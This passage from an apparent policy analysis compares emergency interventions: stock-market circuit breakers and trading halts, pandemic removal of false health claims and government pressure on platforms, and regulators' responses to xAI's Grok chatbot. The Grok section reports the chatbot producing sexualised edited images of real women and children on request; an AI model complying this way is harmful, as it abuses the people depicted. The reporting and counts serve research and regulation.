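The pilot reacted to trades that had already happened, so a single mistaken trade at a penny could halt trading in a healthy share, and somebody still had to cancel the mistaken trade. Limit up-limit down prevents such trades. The SEC approved it on 31 May 2012, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, and it began to replace the pilot in April 2013.

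This is a good record for an emergency response. The regulators started with a crude rule on the shares that mattered most, gave it an expiry date and replaced it once they had a better one. They could take five weeks because the crash was over, but that would have been too slow on the afternoon of the crash.

### The short-selling ban of 2008

The SEC had tried an ad hoc measure two years earlier, during a much slower crisis. Short-sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Many people blamed them for the collapse in bank shares around the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008. On 19 September the SEC used its emergency power to ban most short sales in about 800 financial companies. It amended the order within days, partly so that options dealers could keep hedging, and let the exchanges decide which other companies to add. The list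 grew to nearly 1,000 companies and came to include General Electric. The ban ended on 8 October, after 14 trading days.

Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang later compared the shares on the list with similar shares not on it. Short-selling of large companies' shares on the list fell by about 77%, so the measure passes the compliance test. But those shares became more expensive to trade than the matched ones, and their prices swung more within the day.

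Bank share prices jumped on 19 September, but the Treasury announced a plan that day to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, which would have raised their shares anyway. Boehmer and colleagues found no similar jump in the share prices of companies added to the list later, which suggests that the Treasury's plan caused most of the rise.

Governments around the world banned short-selling at different times and for different shares during the crisis, which let Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano make a wider comparison across 30 countries. They found that the bans made shares harder to trade, especially small ones, and made prices slower to reflect news. The bans did not hold prices up, except possibly for American financial shares, whose prices the rescue plan may also have supported.

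A short-selling ban can also remove buyers, since short-sellers eventually have to buy back what they borrowed. Christopher Cox, the SEC chairman in 2008, said at the end of that year that the commission would not do it again, knowing what it knew by then. The SEC did not repeat the ban in the March 2020 crash, but several European regulators restricted short-selling again, as Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight* (2020) describes.

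### 24 August 2015: a stale index and 1,278 halts

Rules written beforehand can also fail, as the two American rules did in opposite ways on 24 August 2015. Fears about China's economy had sent Asian markets down overnight, and US shares plunged when trading opened at 9:30.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger when it arguably should have. By 9:35 the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8%, and the shares it held had fallen as much as 8% at current prices. But the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, according to the SEC findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index took each share's price from its home exchange, and by 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest.

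Meanwhile, the rule for individual shares halted trading 1,278 times, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. But nearly half of the securities in those baskets had not started trading on the NYSE at the opening that morning, so dealers could not be sure what the funds were worth.

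Gerig and Murphy, who worked for the SEC, looked for differences between the funds that paused and those that did not. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least with it. Investors sell these funds when they want to get out of American shares quickly.

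The pauses then hindered the recovery. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports the SEC's finding that 60% of the halts came as prices were rising from their lows. The band follows recent prices, so after a crash it sits around a price that is far too low. A fund that drops from $100 to $70 by mistake may be paused several times as it climbs back. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, noted that some halts began within a minute of trading opening or reopening.

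Differences in how exchanges restarted trading also made matters worse, and the exchanges agreed to harmonise their procedures the following year, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). They had not finished by March 2020. Two other exchanges extended a reopening auction when the price was too far from the last one, but Nasdaq still lacked this safeguard. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without it were more likely to pause again soon after reopening.

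### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell far enough to trigger both halts. On 7 January it had fallen 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening, and it reached 7% a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

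China's regulator had set the two triggers only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that they might have only minutes before the market closed until the next day. The United States had run into the same problem 18 years earlier, with a wider gap. On 27 October 1997, the only day its breaker triggered before 2020, trading stopped at 2:36 pm, restarted at 3:06 and stopped again for the day at 3:30. Afterwards people in the industry suspected that the two triggers were too low and too close together, and that the threat of an early close had itself encouraged selling.

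*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts added to volatility and delayed price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what people know. Chinese shares rose the day after the suspension but fell steeply again later in January. The breaker probably made two bad days worse, but it did not cause the slump.

### The magnet effect

China's regulator feared the magnet effect, the tendency of a known threshold to draw prices towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a mathematical model of a market in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. This is fairly safe for both sides while the market is open, because the optimists can sell a little whenever prices fall.

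Investors cannot sell during a halt. If bad news arrives while the market is closed, an optimist who bought shares with borrowed money may be unable to repay the loan. So as the price approaches the trigger for a halt, the optimists sell to pay off their loans before trading stops. The pessimists will buy only at the lower price they think the shares are worth. The price therefore falls further than the news justifies, which brings the trigger closer and gives the remaining optimists more reason to sell.

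In the model, volatility rises sharply near the trigger, trading surges and a halt becomes more likely. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that the breaker also tends to lower share prices in general. A halt leaves investors worse off overall if they trade mainly to share risk, but it can help if much of the trading is misguided speculation.

The magnet effect is hard to detect in real markets because a market that has fallen 6% is likely to fall further whether or not there is a breaker at 7%. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits (2020)* avoids part of this problem by looking at shares that were rising. Chinese rules also cap how far each share can move in a day, and a few shares reached their upper limit during the collapse of January 2016. The paper measured how strongly the limit drew those prices upwards. By one measure,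 the pull grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger, which fits the idea that buyers were hurrying to trade before the halt. But this result comes from a small group of unusual shares.

### Do pauses calm prices?

The evidence on pauses in individual shares is better, although the two most careful studies disagree. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared each of 195 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014 with moves of more than 5% in the same share between January 2009 and May 2010, before the rule existed. There were 1,755 comparison events, about nine for each pause.

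Volatility was about twice as high after a pause as after a comparable price move without one, and stayed higher for about 30 minutes. It was also higher in the half hour before the pause, as the magnet effect predicts. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

Pauses did help with price discovery. Traders can place and cancel orders during a pause but not trade, and these orders soon indicated a price close to the one at which trading later settled. Some traders also began to bet against the price move before the pause started, which Hautsch and Horvath attribute to the protection the coming pause offered. The published version (2019) also concludes that pauses improve price discovery but add volatility afterwards.

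*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) is much more favourable about Tokyo's pauses. It covers the 500 most valuable companies on the exchange each year from 2014 to early 2021. Tokyo sets its triggers in fixed amounts of yen that step up with the share price, so one share may pause after a 1.5% move while another at a slightly different price pauses only after a 3% move. This difference has little to do with the day's news, so the paper uses it to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of whatever moved the price.

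Kasahara and Yamada found that shares that paused were more volatile afterwards than shares that didn't, because pauses happen to shares that are already in trouble. Once they corrected for this, a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31%. During the pause, traders placed new orders against the price move, and about 14% of the overnight change had reversed by the time trading began. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently been falling, particularly when the whole market was falling, which is when a regulator most needs it.

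Kasahara and Yamada criticise Hautsch and Horvath for comparing two different periods, since computerised trading and other conditions may have changed after 2010. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't fully explain why the studies differ. Most Tokyo pauses happen at the morning opening and can end as soon as enough orders arrive on the other side, typically after three minutes, whereas an American pause lasts at least five. Hautsch and Horvath also estimated the effect of having a pause rule at all, including what traders do when they expect a pause. Kasahara and Yamada estimated the effect of one more pause in a market that already has the rule, so their figures would not capture any harm caused by having the rule, and the two studies could both be right. A regulator deciding whether to introduce pauses should give more weight to the American study, and one deciding how tight to set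 the triggers should give more weight to the Tokyo study.

### The four halts of March 2020

The current American market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading during the COVID-19 crash. It did so four times in eight trading days, each time after a 7% fall.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
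| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked as intended. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group, which the SEC had asked to review the events, concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also judged them effective.

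The review's weakest claim is that the halts calmed the market. The group showed that prices became steadier after trading resumed, but three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, the most volatile part of almost any day. Prices would probably have steadied later in the morning anyway. On all four days, the index also fell below its halt level after trading resumed. Unlike the review, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group. It found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the halts, but so did trading, especially buying of the shares that had fallen most, and it judged the halts helpful on balance.

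MIT Sloan reported that Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, asked whether trading needed to stop so often during a major fundamental shock. Large parts of the economy were closing in March 2020, and a 15-minute halt could not change that. The best argument for halts is that they give people time to find out whether prices are falling because of news or a lack of buyers, but in this case people mostly knew already.

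The working group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell 6.1% without reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell 12.2% without reaching 13%. These two days are weak evidence against the effect. The index had fallen by 6% or more on only five days since the exchanges introduced limit up-limit down, and on four of them it went on to 7%, which could also be cited as evidence for the effect. Three of those four falls are little evidence either way, because futures had already hit their overnight limits and the market opened close to the trigger. On 18 March alone, prices slid towards 7% over a couple of hours, which gave traders time to rush to sell before a halt.

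The index has since come close to another 7% fall. It fell 5.9% on 11 June 2020, and about 6% on 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Three days later, the Osaka exchange briefly suspended trading in futures on Japan's main share index.

### Getting the settings right

The American breaker has needed several rounds of adjustment, nearly all of them after a bad day.

| Year | Triggers | Length of temporary halts | What prompted the change |
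|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (12% and 19%) | 1 and 2 hours | 22.6% fall on 19 October 1987 |
| 1996–97 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 and 60 minutes | Faster trading systems and higher share prices |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | 30 minutes to 2 hours | The halts of October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes | The flash crash |

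The early triggers were a fixed number of points, so they tightened as the Dow rose, without anyone deciding to tighten them. By October 1997, the 350-point trigger amounted to a fall of only 4.5%, and the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. SEC staff concluded that the triggers needed to be much higher, and the exchanges switched to percentages. A shutdown rule for AI models would start without a comparable record of past events for setting its triggers.

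Halts have become much shorter, and the evidence mostly favours the change. Hautsch and Horvath found that orders settled around a new price soon after a pause began, so the later minutes added little. A shorter halt also weakens the magnet effect, because an investor who can trade again in 15 minutes has less reason to rush than one who has to wait until the next day. Partly for this reason, the American halt at 13% lasts only 15 minutes, and only a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The magnet effect near 20% remains untested, because the index has never come close to falling that far under the current rule.

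With an automatic trigger, nobody has to decide in the middle of a crash whether the fall is bad enough to halt trading, or defend that decision in court the same afternoon. On 16 March 2020 the American trigger halted trading one second after the opening. The drawback is that everyone can see the threshold approaching. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes tying halts to volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. Traders would find such a trigger harder to anticipate but also harder to understand, and no major American exchange uses one for the whole market.

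The exchanges' main remaining problem in 2020 was coordination. CME did not receive the data feed that carries the halt signal, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call with the NYSE and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. Options exchanges had to cancel some 5,000 trades that went through after the four halts began. CME also limited overnight price moves to 5%, so futures had frozen before three of the halts and could not show where share prices were heading. In October 2020 CME raised the limit to 7% and began reopening futures five minutes before shares, so that traders would have a price to go by.

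While preparing a drill in 2019 for the morning after a 20% fall, which has never happened under the current rules, the exchanges also discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. The working group recommended that major trading firms on every exchange take part in at least one halt test a year.

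## Removing false health claims during a pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) kept its emergency declaration for COVID-19 in force for more than three years, from January 2020 to May 2023. During that time, social media companies wrote and revised their own rules on false health claims. Governments pressed the companies to remove more of these claims and to report what they had removed, and some countries made it a crime to spread false information about the virus.

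### How much harm the claims did

The argument for removing false claims quickly is that people who believe them may refuse a vaccine and die. In September 2020, Sahil Loomba and colleagues tested whether false claims make people less willing to be vaccinated. They showed false posts about vaccines to some of about 8,000 people in Britain and the United States, and accurate posts to the others. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false posts lowered that intention by about six percentage points.

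Deaths are harder to estimate. The Council of Canadian Academies, a research body, calculated in 2023 that misinformation caused at least 2,800 deaths in Canada between March and November 2021. The estimate assumes that people who thought the pandemic was a hoax or an exaggeration would otherwise have accepted a vaccine when they became eligible. Some of them probably already distrusted vaccines before they came to believe this, so the true number could be lower.

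Removal can prevent only harm from posts that moderators can call false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 that links flagged by fact-checkers made up 0.3% of American views of vaccine-related links on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that unflagged links that raised doubts about vaccines reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated about 46 times as much, mainly because far more people saw them. One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, drew more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together. The story was true, so no rule against falsehoods would have covered it. Flagged links may have been rare partly because Facebook was already hiding them, so their small share of views does not show that removal was pointless.

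### Facebook's growing list

Before the pandemic, Facebook already had a rule for removing claims that health authorities considered false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.) The company kept changing what the rule covered.

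| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Facebook deletes false claims about cures and shows theories about the virus's origin to fewer people |
| December 2020 | Facebook announces that it will remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines |
| 8 February 2021 | Facebook adds more claims, including that vaccines don't work and that the virus is man-made |
| 26 May 2021 | Facebook stops removing the claim that the virus is man-made |
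| June 2022 | Meta asks its Oversight Board whether to use labels and demotion instead |
| April 2023 | The Board advises keeping the rules while the WHO emergency lasts |
| June 2023 | Meta ends the rules globally |

By the time the Board replied, the list had grown to 80 claims, Tech Policy Press reported. Meta had by then removed 27 million posts and other items from Facebook and Instagram under the policy, according to Digital Watch's *Meta must review its own role in amplifying misinformation, Oversight Board rules*. A list of specific claims is quick to apply because moderators only have to match posts to entries, not judge the science.

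Labels covered far more posts than removals did. Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) reports that Facebook put warnings on about 50 million posts in April 2020, using some 7,500 fact-checking articles and software that finds duplicates. The company reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a label did not go on to view the post, but it didn't say how many people would have viewed the same posts without a label.

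### Fewer posts, but no lasting fall in engagement

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, tested whether the removals reduced people's engagement with antivaccine content. They collected posts from 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used trends from the year before mid-November 2020, when Facebook began a series of removals, to project weekly posts and engagement, then compared the projections with the actual figures up to February 2022. They also tracked pro-vaccine pages and groups to account for anything that affected all discussion of vaccines.

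| | Posts, compared with the projection | Engagement, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Antivaccine pages | −51% | −27% (not statistically significant) |
| Antivaccine groups | −68% | +33% |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28% | −22% |
| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% (not statistically significant) | +9% (not statistically significant) |

Facebook therefore kept its promise, but its users did not engage less with antivaccine content in the long run. In the groups, each remaining post drew roughly four times as much engagement as the projections implied. The remaining content also got worse in some respects. Claims of severe vaccine reactions made up a larger share of posts on antivaccine pages, and links to three video and social sites with looser rules (BitChute, Rumble and Gab) became about three times as common.

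Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to Facebook's design. Pages link to one another, so a reader who loses one page can find another. Pages can also run groups, and several groups often posted the same link within 33 seconds of one another, so copies survived when Facebook deleted one. This coordinated posting fell by more than half, but new groups soon reconnected clusters that Facebook had broken up. The newsfeed also promotes posts that people react to. After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, users of antivaccine pages gave fewer of them and more of the other kinds. A simulation matched the data best when it assumed that removals moved the audience to the remaining pages and groups, which would make even quick removals less effective.

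The evidence is stronger for groups than for pages. For groups, the data rule out a fall in engagement of more than about 6% relative to the pro-vaccine groups. For pages, the data are compatible with a fall of more than 60% or a large rise. The projections were also based on a year when nobody could get a COVID-19 vaccine, and interest in side effects was bound to jump once people could. The pro-vaccine comparison corrects for that only if interest grew equally on both sides.

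*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an analysis of more than 400 million tweets. Twitter started removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and added a "five strikes" rule for suspending repeat offenders in March 2021. Sceptics' share of tweets about vaccines rose from about 25% before the rules to about 60% by the end of 2022, and their tweets were shared more often per follower. The best-known American sceptics' share of the conversation fell, so a study of them alone would have made the policy look successful, but other sceptical communities grew, including Canadian ones and a group of doctors.

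Part of that rise in share may reflect supporters of vaccination losing interest and tweeting less once they had been vaccinated. The study does not claim that the rules caused the growth, but it found that sceptics talked more about civil liberties and suggests that moderation may have provoked a backlash.

### The ban on saying the virus was man-made

On 8 February 2021 Facebook said that, after consulting the WHO and others, it would remove claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It lifted the ban on 26 May, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. That same day, President Biden said US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories, potentially including a laboratory accident, Rappler reported.

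No discovery in those 107 days established where the virus came from. The question was already open in February, when Facebook treated it as settled. By May, 18 scientists had written to the journal *Science* asking investigators to take both a natural origin and a laboratory leak seriously.

The claim also did not fit Facebook's own rule well. Someone who believes that bleach cures COVID-19 may drink it, but it is hard to see how a belief about the virus's origin leads to imminent physical harm. The wording made errors likely, because laboratories store natural viruses, so a virus that escaped from one need not be man-made. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in the US Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), described the ban as covering posts about the laboratory-leak theory in general. He noted that the FBI and the Department of Energy had since judged a leak the more likely explanation,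 though other US agencies disagreed or remained undecided.

Facebook was already using a milder measure, showing posts about the virus's origin to fewer people. Using only that measure would still have restricted a legitimate question, but the posts would have stayed up. Facebook reported only its total removals, more than 16 million by then, so outsiders cannot tell how many people lost posts over this claim.

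Critics also blame such mistakes for a loss of trust. That effect is plausible but hard to measure. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. School closures and party politics could explain much of that fall, so it is weak evidence of the effect of Facebook's rules.

Other entries on the February list, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, were false then and still are. But the ban on saying that vaccines don't prevent the disease became harder to apply fairly in late 2021, when the Omicron variant infected many vaccinated people, although vaccines still protected well against severe illness. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) accepted removal for the duration of the emergency and asked Meta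 to reassess all 80 claims. If Facebook had set a review date for each claim when adding it, the company would have had to reassess the claims much earlier.

### Why the platforms dropped their rules

Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rules on 23 November 2022, less than a month after Elon Musk, a critic of its moderation, bought the company. Meta, by contrast, had tied its rules to the WHO's declaration of an emergency, and it announced in June 2023 that they would no longer apply globally because the WHO had lifted the declaration.

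Meta's rules thus had something close to an expiry date, set by the WHO without regard to Facebook's interests. The drawback was that the WHO was not deciding whether false vaccine claims were still dangerous. Doctors told ABC News that they feared the claims would now reach vulnerable groups such as teenagers, according to Good Morning America. Meta said it was consulting experts about which claims still posed a risk.

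YouTube retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its owner, Alphabet, told Congress that it would offer creators banned under retired rules a way to return. Alphabet also said that Biden administration officials had pressed it to remove pandemic videos that broke none of its rules. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House by then, so Alphabet had reasons to make these statements, just as it had reasons to cooperate with the previous administration.

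### Reports and requests from governments

The European Union started by asking companies for information. In June 2020 the European Commission asked those that had signed its voluntary code on disinformation to report monthly on what they were doing about COVID-19 claims. The first reports appeared that September, and the programme ran into 2022. Companies counted removals, labels, rejected advertisements and visits to official information pages. The Commission complained that the figures were often not broken down by country. The figures were also hard to compare because each company counted differently. The reporting put little pressure on speech, but it could not show whether fewer people believed false claims. The EU created its crisis mechanism for platforms later, in the Digital Services Act.

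Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, a small team in the government department responsible for digital policy, searched for false claims and reported posts to platforms, which gave its reports priority. Ministers said the unit flagged only content that seemed to break the platforms' own rules, and that the platforms decided what to do about it. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records showing that government units had also logged criticism of pandemic policy by politicians, academics and journalists. The government kept the unit but renamed it that year.

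American officials contacted platforms more often and more forcefully. Facebook approached the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2020 for reliable information, and the agency later sent examples of false posts and answered requests for fact checks. In 2021 White House staff questioned Facebook about its rules and pushed for removals. One wrote that the White House was considering its "options on what to do about it". Another, angry that Facebook had only demoted a video by the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", referring to the attack on the Capitol. Officials also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230.

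### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and five social media users later joined them, including three doctors and the health activist Jill Hines. They argued that officials had violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms to suppress lawful speech. District judge Terry Doughty agreed on 4 July 2023 and barred many officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order.

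The Supreme Court threw out the order on 26 June 2024, by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. To have standing, the plaintiffs had to show that at least one platform would probably restrict at least one of them in the near future because of a particular official, and that a court order would prevent it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that platforms had moderated similar posts before officials got involved and had sometimes refused officials' requests. Hines came closest to showing a link, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC. Those contacts had largely died down by 2022, but Facebook was still enforcing its rules in 2023.

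Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that officials had coerced Facebook and that the Court was letting the coercion stand. He stressed how much Facebook depends on the government, which can bring antitrust cases and rewrite Section 230. He thought officials would learn from the decision that a coercive campaign can succeed if it is subtle enough.

The justices disagreed even about the February 2021 rules. Barrett treated them as Facebook's own decision because the company announced them before White House officials began communicating with it. Alito cited internal Facebook documents, published by a congressional committee, that attributed the rule change about the virus's origin to tense conversations with the new administration. One executive wrote that the company had been under pressure "from the administration and others". Internal messages are better evidence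 of motive than a press release, so Alito has the stronger case on that rule. But this doesn't show that pressure caused the millions of other removals, many of which began under President Trump.

The ruling makes it hard to challenge informal pressure from officials during an emergency. Officials pressed hardest in 2021, and the plaintiffs sued after the pressure had eased, which counted against them. If they had sued in spring 2021, they would have had little evidence, because many of the emails came out only through the lawsuit. A claim for damages would depend on past harm rather than the risk of future harm, but the Supreme Court has made such claims against federal officials very difficult.

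On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order accusing the Biden administration of censorship, so the government no longer wanted to defend the case. Two of the plaintiffs later joined the government, and one of them, Jay Bhattacharya, became director of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case. On 23 March 2026 the parties signed a settlement, the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, and Doughty approved it two days later.

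For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening five platforms with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' posts. The agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false. If they break the terms, they get at least 15 business days to fix the violation. After that, the judge can only declare statements void and order the agencies to retract them. The decree does not bind the White House, whose staff sent the harshest messages.

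The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* presented the settlement as protection against a "censorship regime". DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, replies that no court found this and that the decree disclaims any admission. The Brownstone Institute, which opposed pandemic restrictions, dismissed the government's concessions as "decorative", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). Both criticisms seem fair, and officials in the next pandemic still have no ruling on where persuasion becomes coercion.

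### Laws against false news

Some governments punished speakers directly. The International Press Institute, a press freedom group, counted 17 countries that passed laws or decrees against false information between March and October 2020.

On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government rule by decree with no end date and widened the crime of scaremongering. Anyone who publicly spread a falsehood or a distorted fact that could obstruct the emergency response faced one to five years in prison. In May, police detained a 64-year-old man who had called Prime Minister Viktor Orbán a tyrant on Facebook, and an opposition party member who had posted about hospitals emptying beds. Prosecutors charged neither of them. Hungary's Constitutional Court upheld the offence that summer but limited it to people who know their statements are false.

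Neither post concerned a fake cure. The public also needed to know about hospital capacity, and police can discourage people from discussing it even if nobody is convicted. Supporters of such laws can reply that platforms were slow and that a real threat of punishment deters people who lie for profit. The detentions are on record, but nobody seems to have measured whether fewer false claims circulated in countries with these laws.

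| Country | Measure in 2020 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Wider crime of scaremongering, up to five years in prison | Stayed in the criminal code after the first emergency ended in June 2020 |
| Russia | New crimes of spreading false information about public dangers, up to five years | Stayed in the criminal code |
| South Africa | Regulation against deceiving people about COVID-19, up to six months | Lapsed with the state of disaster in April 2022 |
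| Romania | Power to block websites that spread false information | Lapsed with the state of emergency in May 2020 |
| Bolivia | Decrees making misinformation about the virus a crime | Government withdrew the provisions in May 2020 after protests |

Measures that rested on a declared emergency ended when the emergency did, but those that governments wrote into the criminal code remained in force. In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia added an article to the part of its criminal code that contained its pandemic measures. The new article punishes "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison.

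## Ordering a company to change or withdraw an AI product

During the pandemic, platforms could only react to false claims that other people had written. When a company's own AI product makes the harmful material, a regulator can order the company to change the product or switch it off.

The largest case so far concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users of X can tag Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, people began replying to photos of women and children with requests to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the edited pictures in the same thread. Previously an abuser had to find a tool, upload a photo, make the image in private and then publish it. On X a single reply replaced all these steps, so a takedown deadline could only start once the image was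 already public.

### What researchers counted

The most detailed study began after the worst was over. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026, using ten accounts that loaded the newest replies at random times. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model that can interpret pictures flagged 2,643 of these as cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher checked every flagged case by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the share is 2.94%.

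Such cases turned up throughout the five weeks, usually making up a few percent of the day's image conversations and once about 6%. About 81% of the people targeted presented as women. Nearly a quarter were private individuals, though this figure is rough because the AI model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time. Of the 839 users who obtained such images, 170 did so more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine of these repeat users accounted for a fifth of all cases.

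The 3% could be too low because X may have deleted some of the worst images before the team could retrieve them. A single checker can also err in either direction. X had refused the team's request for data in late 2025. That December, the European Commission found that X had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA) by denying researchers effective access to public data, according to the law journal eucrim.

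Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images, including those of men and children. Its random sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

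*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, is the only one of these counts that uses the same measure before and after X's first restrictions.

| Period | Who counted | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| 29 December to 8 January | CCDH | 20,000 images | 65% were sexualised |
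| 1 to 7 January | Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | At least 41% sexualised women |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Not stated | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations | 3% produced a sexualised image of a real person on explicit request |

The table's 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable, because CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. They point out that their study has no baseline from before the restrictions, so it cannot show whether the problem had shrunk.

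### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Musk posts the bikini picture, and requests surge |
| 2 January 2026 | India gives X 72 hours to report what it has done; French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 7 January | X replies to India after a two-day extension |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
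| 8–9 January | X limits image making by Grok's account to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
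| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal DSA case |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block on conditions |

India was the first to set a deadline. The IT ministry told X to stop the creation and spread of illegal images immediately, audit how Grok handles requests and suspend users who broke the rules, according to Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*. The deadline, 72 hours, was for a written report on those steps. X's reply described its policies at length, but the government said the reply lacked detail on what X had removed and would change. At the average rate for that period, Grok's account would have posted more than two million images of all kinds between the notice and the reply.

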